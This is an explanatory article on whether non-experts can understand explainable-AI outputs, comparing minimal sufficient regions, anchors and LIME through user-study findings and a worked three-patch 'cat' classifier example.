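# Can non-experts understand minimal regions, LIME and integrated gradients?

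## What would it mean to read an explanation correctly?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the part of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model gave its answer. Modern models contain millions of numbers set by automatic training, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. Researchers have written programs that take a trained model and a single input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and produce a coloured picture, a bar chart or sometimes a short rule, which is small enough for a person to look at. Engineers use these outputs to find faults. Doctors, job seekers and borrowers may see them too, usually without any training in machine learning, and researchers have rarely checked what such readers take from them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) gathered 18,254 papers on explainability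 and interpretability and found that 128 of them, or 0.7 per cent, reported a study with people of any kind.

### Scores, slopes and heat maps

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, gives every photograph a score for each of 1,000 classes. Each score works like a probability. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* applies VGG-16 to a photograph of a dog beside a book, and "greyhound" gets the highest score, 35 per cent.

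A feature is one piece of the input, such as a pixel or a larger patch in a photograph, a word in a text, or the applicant's income in a loan application. Every feature has a slope, also called a gradient, which measures how steeply the model's score would rise or fall if the feature changed slightly. For example, a pixel's gradient measures how the greyhound score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. An attribution is a number that expresses a feature's contribution to one prediction.

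Some methods use the slope itself as the attribution, but the slope can be the same for every picture. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) shows this with a simple model that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The slope for each pixel is then just its weight, so photographs of a dog and an empty street would get identical maps, and a reader couldn't use either map to find which parts of that picture counted. Multiplying each weight by the pixel's actual value gives a number that does depend on the picture.

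A heat map, also called a saliency map when it is made for an image, colours every pixel by its attribution. The chapter compares three heat maps of the greyhound photograph. The first shows raw slopes, and the second averages the slopes over noisy copies of the photograph. Both colour the dog and some areas around the book. The third, Grad-CAM, takes its slopes at a late layer of the network and colours only the book. Nobody can be certain which map is right, because there is no independent record of what the network used.

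The three methods produce different kinds of output. A minimal sufficient region is a part of the input that keeps the model's score above a threshold on its own and contains no smaller part that does so. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal pushes the score below a threshold. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines such a pair for images. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) hides random pieces of the input many times, fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, and outputs the weights. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image, and moves in small steps towards the real input. It adds up each feature's slopes along the way, scaled by how much the feature changed.

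Many user studies use a fourth method, SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. SHAP values, like the attributions from integrated gradients, add up to the difference between the scores for the input and a reference. Participants often see SHAP values in the same kind of bar chart as LIME weights.

### Semantic directness

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) examines why some computer interfaces feel direct and others don't. It gives the example of someone who wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank. If a meter shows only the current level, the person has to watch it for a while and work out the rate in their head. A display of the rate itself removes that work, and the paper calls it more semantically direct. The paper distinguishes this semantic distance from a second distance, between how a sign physically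 looks and what it means.

The same split is useful for explanations. Colours, legends and bar lengths are part of how an explanation looks, which is separate from what its numbers or regions mean by definition. A very clear heat map can show a quantity that few of its viewers could explain. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, want researchers to test an algorithm's output separately from its presentation. Most user studies can't do that, because participants in a study of LIME, for example, see its weights in a particular chart with a particular caption.

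The semantic directness of an explanation is how close its literal definition is to a statement about the model that a reader without machine-learning training can restate and check. To judge how direct a method is, we can ask what its output means as a statement about the model, what the reader must know about how the output is constructed to restate that statement, and whether the reader could check it by changing the input.

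A minimal region means roughly that the model still outputs "cat" when given only that part of the image. LIME describes the weights of another, simpler model, and integrated gradients describes a sum of slopes. Fong and Vedaldi had this sort of difference in mind when they complained that the meaning of most earlier heat maps "remains unclear". They proposed treating an explanation as a rule that predicts how the model will respond to certain inputs, so that anyone can count how often the rule is right.

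With all three methods, readers need to know how the explanation was constructed. Anyone restating a minimal region has to know the threshold and what "hidden" meant, since blurring a patch, greying it out and filling it with noise can produce different scores. For LIME, they have to know how the program made and weighted its random variants, and for integrated gradients, they have to know the baseline and the path.

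Fong and Vedaldi checked another method's heat map, which had highlighted the back bumper of a truck. When they obscured a box over the bumper, the truck score rose from 0.717 to 0.850. This refutes what most people would have taken the heat map to mean, that hiding the bumper would lower the score, though strictly not the heat map itself, because its definition doesn't cover what happens when the bumper is hidden.

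There is no accepted scale for any of this. Hutchins and colleagues did not think directness could be quantified in itself, and they tied it to the user's task. For example, a piano is more direct than a violin for producing a middle C, but a violin can be more direct for shaping the sound of a note. A borrower who wants to know what to change in a refused application may learn little from a region that was sufficient for the refusal, even if its meaning is plain. A plainer definition also doesn't necessarily lead to better reading. It could make people more willing to read things into the explanation, and Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) report something like that in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* for the explanation types they tested.

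### Five things people call "understanding"

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, whether or not anyone understands it. Researchers often measure it without human participants, for instance by deleting the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the model's score falls. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a full list of a network's parameters would be entirely faithful but useless to a human reader.

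Understanding an explanation means knowing both what it conveys and what it leaves unsettled. Xuan and colleagues tested both with 200 people. For every explanation, they wrote one statement that it supports and one that it leaves unsettled, and asked participants to judge each. A counterfactual explanation, for example, names the smallest change to an input that would lead to the desired decision. It doesn't rank features by importance, but a reader can easily infer a ranking from it. That would be an out-of-scope inference, a conclusion the explanation does not support.

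Understanding the model is harder than understanding the explanation, because the reader has to work out how the model produced what is on the screen. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 user studies and concluded that understanding the explanation cannot substitute for understanding the model. In one of those studies, most of the domain experts found the charts easy to interpret and could identify the major and minor factors, but still did not get a meaningful explanation of the model.

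An explanation can help people do a task without their understanding it in any of these ways. In a study of fairness metrics rather than attributions, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard of metrics for a job-matching system. Most participants correctly identified the group that the system disadvantaged most, but their median score on a test of how the dashboard and its metrics worked was 39.6 per cent beforehand and 43.2 per cent afterwards.

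Liking an explanation, or trusting the system more because of it, is different from reading it correctly. An explanation can also persuade someone that they understand when they don't. Sokol and Vogt recall an old experiment at a copying machine in which people responded to a "placebic" explanation, which had the form of a reason but no content.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured several of these in one experiment with 200 people recruited online. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 66 said they had a technical background. Participants saw wobbly curves and had to predict whether an AI would put each in class A or class B. The AI was a simulation with a known rule. A peak at one spot meant A and a valley there meant B, but the random wobble also contained peaks and valleys of similar size. Heat-map colouring marked the spot. It was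 fully correct for a quarter of the participants, and for the others it overlapped the true spot by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Everyone did 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without.

| Overlap of colouring with the true spot | Average share of correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
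| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness helped, but many people remained near chance even when the explanations were perfectly faithful. Some people also predicted well without naming the rule. With fully correct colouring, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 test rounds right; 12 of them named the rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have known more than they managed to write, because an abstract shape is hard to describe in a sentence or two. Although the group with the worst colouring did barely better than chance, 37 per cent of them agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59 per cent of the group with the best colouring.

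### How studies measure it

Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's answer, a task called forward simulation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe a person getting an input and an explanation and having to give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They also describe a counterfactual version, in which the person works out what change to the input would produce a different output.

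Test procedures vary a lot between studies, and the differences matter. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls for agreement on procedure and lists three earlier experiments that used the same examples for teaching and testing. An explanation that stays visible during the test may give away the answer, so Colin and colleagues hide it then. Baer and colleagues kept it visible but made sure that the location of the colouring carried no information about the class. People can also answer from background knowledge, since anyone can guess that a classifier will label a photograph of a cat "cat", with or without a heat map. Colin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the accuracy of people who trained with explanations by the accuracy of people who trained without them, so a ratio of 1 means the explanations didn't help. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) adds comprehension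 questions for the same reason.

Those questions are directly about the explanation or the model. Verheyden and colleagues distinguish fact questions, simulation questions and articulation questions, the last of which people answer in their own words. Multiple-choice questions tend to overstate understanding, since people can guess an answer or recognise one they could not have produced. The test by Verheyden and colleagues offered an "I don't know" option and left six of its nine items open-ended. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants answered five questions about each of two credit applicants they had not seen before, without being able to look the answers up in the system. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), participants could no longer see the explanation when they answered the questions, so the scores reflect memory as well as comprehension. Verheyden and colleagues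 know of no shared guidelines for writing such tests, so it is risky to compare percentages across studies.

Self-report is the easiest measure to collect. Typically, users rate their agreement with a statement such as "I understood the information presented in this explanation", an item from *Learning from How Users Interpret*. Of the 33 healthcare studies in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review that looked at understanding, 17 relied on self-report alone, and only two used questionnaires to elicit the user's mental model. The widely used Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces in full, has eight items, including one each on understanding how the model works, satisfaction, usefulness for the intended goals, and being able to judge when to trust the model. A single average over the scale would combine most of what the previous section separated.

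Self-ratings also track tested understanding poorly. In Verheyden and colleagues' study, self-ratings followed how familiar people already were with the subject. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between self-ratings and prediction accuracy, averaged over the four groups, was at most 0.24. Ratings show how people feel about what they saw, so evidence that non-experts read an explanation correctly has to come mainly from questions about the explanation itself, including what it leaves open. Forward simulation adds some evidence about how well they understand the model.

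### A cat in three patches

With a real network nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it helps to have a model small enough to see through. Suppose a classifier gives photographs a "cat" score that depends on three patches: the ear (*a*), the whiskers (*b*) and the fur (*c*). Each is 1 when the patch is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and the score is

*f* = 0.1 + 0.6(*a* + *b* − *ab*) + 0.2*c*

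The bracket equals 1 if the ear or the whiskers or both are visible, and 0 if both are hidden. Three patches allow eight pictures:

| Visible patches | Cat score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| fur | 0.3 |
| ear | 0.7 |
| whiskers | 0.7 |
| ear and whiskers | 0.7 |
| ear and fur | 0.9 |
| whiskers and fur | 0.9 |
| ear, whiskers and fur | 0.9 |

The formula also gives a score for values between 0 and 1, which one can picture as a patch that has partly faded.

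Fur adds 0.2 to the score whatever else is visible. The ear and the whiskers are interchangeable evidence, so either one adds 0.6 and the other then adds nothing. Uncovering the ear therefore raises the score by 0.6 if the whiskers are hidden, but doesn't change it if they are visible. Any method that gives the ear a single number needs a rule for combining these two effects.

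## What does a minimal region say about a model?

A minimal region is a set of patches that keeps the cat score above a chosen threshold, say 0.6, on its own, but no longer does if any patch is removed. The table contains two, the ear and the whiskers, which each score 0.7 alone. The fur alone scores only 0.3. The method doesn't assign the ear a number. Instead, each region gives a plain sentence, such as "with only the ear visible, the model's output is still 'cat'", which anyone who can run the model can check by covering the rest of the photograph.

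The sentence is true, but it is easy to read too much into it. Covering the ear in the full photograph, for instance, leaves the score unchanged at 0.9.

### Enough and needed

To find the smallest sufficient region in Dabkowski and Gal's sense, a program has to solve this problem:

minimise the size of *S* subject to score(*S*) ≥ *t*

Here *S* is a set of patches, score(*S*) is the model's score when only those patches are visible, and *t* is the threshold. A destroying region is the part to hide rather than keep, so its condition is score(everything except *S*) < *t*.

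"Smallest" is a little stricter than "minimal", since a minimal region of five patches can exist in the same photograph as one of two patches. In the cat example the difference doesn't matter at a threshold of 0.6, since both sufficient regions are single patches. To destroy the answer, one has to hide the ear and the whiskers together, which leaves 0.3. Hiding the ear and the fur leaves 0.7. Other thresholds give other regions:

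| Threshold | Minimal sufficient regions | Smallest destroying region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ear; whiskers; fur | all three patches |
| 0.6 | ear; whiskers | ear and whiskers |
| 0.8 | ear and fur; whiskers and fur | fur |

With a threshold of 0.6, no minimal region includes the fur, although it adds 0.2 to every picture's score. With a threshold of 0.8, both minimal regions include it, and hiding it alone brings the score below the threshold. So even when a region is enough to reach the threshold, a patch outside it may still affect the score, and a patch inside it may not be needed.

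"Needed" also has more than one meaning. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features necessary only if removing it brings the model's score close to its average with no features fixed. Hiding the ear and the whiskers leaves a score of 0.3, while a blank picture scores 0.1, so with a tolerance of 0.1, only the set of all three patches would count as necessary.

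The two kinds of region can look very different on a real photograph. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a photograph of several seals, in which the sufficient region is a small patch containing parts of one seal's face, including whiskers. The classifier is over 90 per cent confident that this patch shows a seal, although Dabkowski and Gal think a person would struggle to recognise it. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence from every seal in the picture.

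One reason to look for the smallest region, even though it can be hard to recognise, is that the whole input is trivially sufficient, so some limit on size is unavoidable. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) attributes the preference for small sets to a "widely held belief" that they are easier to interpret. The seal example suggests that this is not always true.

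### Learning a mask

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and nobody can try every subset of them. Fong and Vedaldi adjust a mask gradually instead. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel alone, 0 replaces it completely, and values in between replace it partly. In the deletion version, the program looks for the mask that minimises

*λ* × (amount deleted) + score of the edited image

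and in the preservation version, the mask that minimises

*λ* × (amount kept) − score of the edited image

where *λ* sets the price of each pixel. The deletion version starts from a small blurred circle in the middle of the photograph. The program calculates how the total would change if each mask value moved slightly, moves them all in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this 300 times.

This simple recipe has a flaw. Neural networks react strongly to some patterns that hardly ever occur in photographs, and the procedure tends to find them. In one example, the mask was supposed to delete a pole but drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky, and the classifier no longer recognised the image. Fong and Vedaldi therefore add a penalty on roughness, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values. They also learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and stretch it over the photograph,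 and they shift it by a few pixels at random so that it can't depend on exact alignment. The deletion version then minimises

*λ*₁ × (amount deleted) + *λ*₂ × (roughness) + average score over the small shifts

None of these formulas contains a threshold. In the cat example, suppose the preservation version applies a penalty of *λ* for each visible patch. When *λ* is between 0.2 and 0.6, the best mask shows only the ear or only the whiskers. Below 0.2 it also shows the fur, and above 0.6 it shows nothing. So a learned mask doesn't by itself guarantee that the score stays above a particular threshold, and someone has to run the model on the edited image to find out.

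Fong and Vedaldi have this check in mind when they treat an explanation as a rule that predicts the model's response. One of their examples is the rule that a classifier gives the same answer when a photograph is rotated. We can test this rule by rotating many photographs and counting the failures. A rule that holds for rotations up to 45 degrees is more informative than one that holds only up to 5. For a deletion mask, the rule is that the score will fall when the part it marks is removed. Fong and Vedaldi simplified their masks, applied them to 5,000 photographs with three kinds of filling, and found that the scores dropped quickly with all three.

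For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by obscuring each object by hand, and hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did. They also looked through some of the training photographs, in which spoons seemed to be more common than jars.

Dabkowski and Gal use a formula that rewards a mask when the visible part keeps the score high and the remainder scores low. In the cat example, that favors the ear and whiskers together, which score 0.7 and leave a remainder that scores 0.3. This region isn't minimal at a threshold of 0.6, because it would still reach the threshold with either patch removed. They also trained a second network that draws masks for more than a hundred images per second. Its output is a guess at a good mask, so the plain sentence again needs checking for each image.

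*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a recent version of the learned mask, built to preserve whichever output of a network the user chooses. The program also learns the size limit, with a penalty for every increase. It replaces the pixels outside the mask with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a strongly distorted copy of the photograph, so that leftover colours and textures can't help preserve the output. While it learns, the program also crops, rotates and recolours the edited image at random. The standard run takes 2,000 steps, or about 40 seconds per image on one graphics card.

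Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10 per cent of pixels that each of several methods ranked highest and estimated the rest from their neighbours. On one common classifier, the probability of the original class averaged 74.2 per cent for SEAMS, 56.4 per cent for the best rival and 51.0 per cent for integrated gradients. SEAMS's lead is not surprising, because it optimises for roughly this property and the others mostly don't. But the results do show that a heat map's brightest pixels are not generally the best choice for a sufficient set.

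### Searching piece by piece

Other methods keep each piece either fully visible or fully hidden. The simplest is greedy removal. Dabkowski and Gal describe an earlier method that repeatedly replaces patches with the average colour, choosing patches whose replacement preserves the class score, until only the important parts remain.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, turned this idea into a procedure for finding what they call sufficient input subsets. It works for text and other data as well as images, and only needs the model's scores. On the cat photograph with a threshold of 0.6, it goes like this:

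1. Hide each patch in turn. Without the ear the score is 0.9, without the whiskers 0.9, and without the fur 0.7.
2. Permanently hide the patch that costs least. The ear and the whiskers tie, so suppose that the ear goes.
3. Repeat with what is left. Hiding the fur leaves 0.7 and hiding the whiskers leaves 0.3, so the fur goes next and the whiskers last.
4. Put patches back in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The whiskers alone are enough, so they are the first subset.
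5. Set the whiskers aside and start again with the ear and the fur. This gives the ear as the second subset.
6. Stop, because the fur alone scores only 0.3.

Hiding everything the procedure has found must bring the score below the threshold, so the whole collection is also a destroying region, though not always the smallest one. The procedure guarantees a slightly weaker kind of minimality than the definition requires. No single piece can be dropped from a subset, but dropping several at once might occasionally still leave enough to reach the threshold.

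The way the tie in step 2 was broken decided which subset came first. A program that stopped after one subset would have reported the whiskers but not the ear, for a reason unrelated to the model. Tie-breaking can also leave visible patterns in real images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that the pixels selected for one network clustered along the bottom border of the images, and traced the cluster to how their program broke ties.

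Even the full procedure can miss valid answers, because its subsets cannot overlap. At a threshold of 0.8, it finds the whiskers with the fur and removes both. Only the ear is left, and it scores 0.7 alone, so the procedure stops without finding another valid answer, the ear with the fur. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) gives a similar example for text, a review in which "tastes good" and "tastes refreshing" are each sufficient. A search for non-overlapping subsets cannot return both, because they share the word "tastes".

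Beam search can find regions that overlap. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divide each photograph into 49 square patches and start from those that an existing heat map ranks highest. They add patches to several sets at once, run the classifier on every extended set, and keep only the best few at each round. A set is finished when its score reaches 90 per cent of the full photograph's score. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, apply the search to superpixels, irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They use the same threshold and blur everything outside the set. Matching the superpixels to named parts then lets them describe a region as "head, wing, beak".

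Shitole and colleagues ran their search on 50,000 photographs. For 80 per cent of them, a region of at most ten patches, about a fifth of the image, was enough. The widest search found an average of 1.87 regions per photograph when regions could share no patches, and 4.51 when two regions could share one. These averages fit badly with the paper's breakdown, in which 79 per cent of photographs have exactly one region in the first case and 59 per cent in the second. Even if the breakdown is right and the averages are too high, a sizeable minority of photographs have more than one valid region, and there may be others that the search missed because it doesn't try every combination.

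In other kinds of model, a single prediction can have too many smallest sufficient sets to display. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), the number can be exponential for a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series of simple tests. A summary could instead group the features into those that belong to all of these sets, those that belong to only some, and those that belong to none. For the cat at 0.6, the ear and the whiskers would be in "some" and the fur in "none".

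Shitole and colleagues display up to three regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each region, they draw the versions with a patch removed and give the new scores, so the viewer can see which patches the region's score depends on. They tested the resulting graphs with students. Seeing several regions side by side makes it harder to believe that one of them is the only reason for the model's prediction, though the viewer has more to take in.

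A single mask can be especially misleading when an image contains several copies of the same object. For a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to cover only one or a few, because one is enough for the model's prediction. Trędowicz and colleagues call this a consequence of the definition rather than a fault. It does follow from the definition, but a viewer could still easily conclude that the model had overlooked the other strawberries.

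They also measured how much masks agree by dividing the area that two masks share by the area they cover together. The result was about 0.6 for the same network with different random starts, and 0.13 for two different networks given the same photograph. A minimal region therefore describes one particular model, not what makes a strawberry recognisable.

### What goes in the gap

Removing part of a photograph means replacing it with something else, and Dabkowski and Gal point out that every replacement adds evidence of its own. If the filling is plain green, the classifier may treat it as grass and raise the score for giraffes. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves much of the original information, especially in pictures of seashores or mountains, where broad shapes make up most of the content.

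Shitole and colleagues compared blurring with black and could explain more photographs with a given number of patches when they blurred the rest. They suspect that black patches create false edges that lower the classifier's score. Trędowicz and colleagues give figures for individual photographs. They took masks that they had learned with the blurred and distorted filling, and measured the probability of the original class with the rest of the image either grey or blurred:

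| Photograph | Rest grey | Rest blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Average of ten photographs | 0.682 | 0.934 |

The claim "these pixels are enough" holds either way for the carousel, but for the coucal it holds only if a blurred version of the rest of the image counts as nothing, which most people would probably reject. Trędowicz and colleagues accept this and describe their masks as sufficient together with the filling, so a caption that left out the filling would overstate the result.

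One response is to vary the filling. While training their mask-drawing network, Dabkowski and Gal used a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that no mask could depend on a single filling. They scored the finished masks without any filling, by cutting out the tightest rectangle around the region, enlarging it and giving it to the classifier. This also changes the image, because the rectangle includes some pixels outside the region and stretching it distorts the region's shape.

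### Rules that cover many inputs

If a region passes with one filling, the model has kept its answer on one edited picture. Saying that the region is enough for the answer sounds broader, as if the answer would stay the same whatever the rest of the picture contained. An anchor comes closer to that broader claim. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines it as an if-then rule that holds for the input and almost always leads to the same prediction when the other features change. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is that the model predicts a positive review if "not" and "bad" both appear.

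Two numbers describe a rule *A* for an input *x*. Let *z* be a random variant of *x*, and let *f* be the model's answer.

precision(*A*) = probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *A* holds for *z*

coverage(*A*) = probability that *A* holds for *z*

The search looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that very likely have a precision of at least 95 per cent. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, running the model on random variants to estimate which addition helps most.

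In the cat example, each patch is visible or hidden on the toss of a coin, and the model answers "cat" when its score is 0.6 or above. It gives that answer for six of the eight possible pictures, so an empty rule has a precision of 75 per cent. The rule "the fur is visible" is no more precise than the empty rule. "The ear is visible" has a precision of 100 per cent and covers half of the pictures. Adding the fur to that rule would halve its coverage without improving its precision, so the anchor is the ear or, equally well, the whiskers.

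Some anchors are easy to restate. For a model of loans, one anchor was that a credit score of 649 or below leads to the prediction "bad loan". For a system that answers questions about a photograph, the word "What" was enough to get the answer "dog", even in a nonsense question about a toenail in a flowchart. But an anchor allows exceptions, up to one variant in twenty at the usual setting. Its precision and coverage also depend on how the program makes the variants. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the other words with random ones of a similar meaning and the same part of speech. For images, they laid other photographs over the hidden parts, which produced "admittedly bizarre" pictures, such as a beagle underwater or with a human body.

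### Inputs the model never met in training

Masked pictures are also unusual inputs for the model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses a simple example to show why this matters. A language model is trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative, and then the word is replaced with a special marker for missing text. The marker never occurred in training, so the model's score for it depends largely on the model's random starting values and its designer's settings. An explanation based on that score also reflects those values and settings, while people expect it to reflect what the model learned.

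Filling the gaps with realistic content isn't automatically neutral, because the new content may carry misleading evidence of its own. Hase and colleagues removed random words from the inputs to two language models in five ways, one of which replaced them with plausible words from another language model. Accuracy with these generated words was regularly more than 10 points below accuracy with the best method. The two methods that disturbed the models least were using the special marker and having the network ignore the missing positions. These tests used only text, and the results could differ for photographs.

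Their solution is to add a copy of each training example with most of its words hidden, so that the model has been trained on such inputs before anyone explains it. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and nearly erased the differences between the kinds of filling they trained with. On one dataset, a random search had previously found small sets of words that kept the model's full confidence. After the new training, even the best sets it found lowered confidence by about 15 points. Some of the earlier sets had apparently been "enough" only because the model reacted oddly to gaps. Only people who can retrain the model can use this solution, and their explanations then describe the retrained model rather than the original.

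Odd reactions to gaps can't account for every strange region. Carter and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient subsets of individual pixels in very small photographs. On average, less than 5 per cent of the pixels kept the classifiers at least 99 per cent confident, although the scattered dots looked like nonsense to people. One network classified its own 5 per cent fragments with 94.8 per cent accuracy, while three other networks managed between 25.8 and 29.2 per cent on the same fragments. Yet new networks trained only on such fragments did almost as well on fragments of unseen photographs as ordinary networks do on whole photographs. The dots must therefore carry real regularities of the dataset. A reader can confirm that the pixels are enough by running the model, but still can't put into words what they show.

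## What does a LIME explanation say about a model?

LIME gives the ear and the whiskers a number each, which minimal regions do not. It builds a second, much simpler model, called a local surrogate, that approximates the classifier's scores on altered versions of the photograph. The numbers in the explanation are this model's weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), two years before they proposed anchors.

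### Building the imitation

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what the public LIME software does with a photograph by default:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments there were about 60 per photograph.
2. Toss a coin for each superpixel, and on tails replace it with its own average colour. Repeat this until there are 1,000 altered photographs.
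3. Run the classifier on all of them and record the score for the class in question.
4. Give every altered photograph a closeness between 0 and 1, which is higher when fewer superpixels are missing.
5. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the score from a list of the visible superpixels. Errors on the closest photographs count most.
6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive weights, usually five.

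The fit in step 5 looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

sum over all variants *z* of [ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² ] + Ω(*g*)

Here *z* is one altered version of the input *x*, *f*(*z*) is the classifier's score for it, and *g*(*z*) is the surrogate's score. For the three-patch cat, *g* has the form *w*₀ + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₃*c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are again 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a hidden one. The squared difference measures the surrogate's error on that variant, and π(*z*) is the closeness. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to

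π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

where *D* measures the distance between the input and the variant, and *σ* is a width that someone has to choose. With a small width, only variants that are almost identical to the input count. With a very large one, all variants count about equally.

The last term, Ω(*g*), penalizes complexity. In the 2016 paper it is zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* pieces and infinite if it uses more, so the reader never sees more than *K* weights. Finding the best *K* pieces exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with a faster approximate method and then fit the weights. By default, the software mildly penalizes large weights, which makes almost no difference with 1,000 variants.

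LIME needs a different way to switch features off in tables. Explainable Intelligent Systems, in an introduction to LIME for the general public, gives the example of blood pressure, which can't be set to zero without changing the prediction. The software avoids this by dividing each numerical feature into four bins, each containing a quarter of the data. To make a variant, it picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate's only inputs are whether each feature is in the same bin as the applicant's own value. After 5,000 variants, the reader gets a bar chart with labels such as "income between 22,000 and 35,000".

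*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that two applicants who fall into the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise, and that an applicant who crosses a bin boundary can get a completely different one. The software also draws each feature independently, so it ignores how features tend to go together.

### How near is near?

With only three patches, we can use all eight pictures of the cat instead of a random sample. If they all count equally, the best fit is

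*g* = 0.25 + 0.3*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c*

The ear's weight is 0.3, which is the average score of the four pictures with the ear (0.8) minus the average of the four without it (0.5). It is also the average of the ear's two effects, 0.6 when the whiskers are hidden and 0 when they are visible. The surrogate is off by 0.15 on every picture. For the full photograph it gives 1.05, although the model's actual score is 0.9 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

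Now suppose that only the full photograph and the three pictures with a single patch removed count as near. Removing the ear or the whiskers changes nothing, and removing the fur costs 0.2, so the weights are 0, 0 and 0.2. The software's default closeness formula gives something in between:

| Pictures that count as near | Ear | Whiskers | Fur | Surrogate's score for the full photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
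| All eight, equally | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| All eight, with the default closeness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| The full photograph and the three single removals | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The model and the photograph are the same in all three rows, but the fur goes from last place to first. Each explanation is good at predicting the effects of different edits. If we hide the ear and the whiskers together, the score falls by 0.6, as the equal weighting predicts, while the narrow weighting predicts no change. If we hide only the ear, the narrow weighting correctly predicts no change, while the equal weighting wrongly predicts a fall of 0.3. The documentation of ELI5, a software library with its own version of LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

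The default neighbourhood is also wider than "local" suggests. In the formula for images, a photograph with half of its superpixels missing still has a closeness of about 0.5. The coin tosses remove about half of the superpixels in nearly all of the 1,000 variants, so an explanation of an intact photograph rests mostly on photographs with roughly half their content gone, the sort of unusual inputs that Hase and colleagues worried about. For tables, under the settings that Garreau and von Luxburg describe, a variant that differs from the applicant in every bin still counts about half as much as one that matches in all bins.

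A wide neighbourhood can bring in features that are irrelevant to the case. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) study models that use different features in different regions. For example, a lender's model might use salary for employees and turnover for the self-employed. Some variants of an employee's application describe self-employed people, so LIME can give turnover some weight even though the model ignored it for this applicant. Amoukou and Brunel argue that this can happen even when the features are unrelated to each other and the calculations are exact, so more computing power wouldn't fix it.

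### The sentence behind a bar

The ear's bar in the middle row of the table means roughly that a visible ear adds 0.14 to a weighted sum of the three patches. LIME chooses the weights so that the sum best imitates the model's cat score on altered versions of this photograph, and versions with fewer missing patches count for more. A bar labelled "ear" conveys very little of this.

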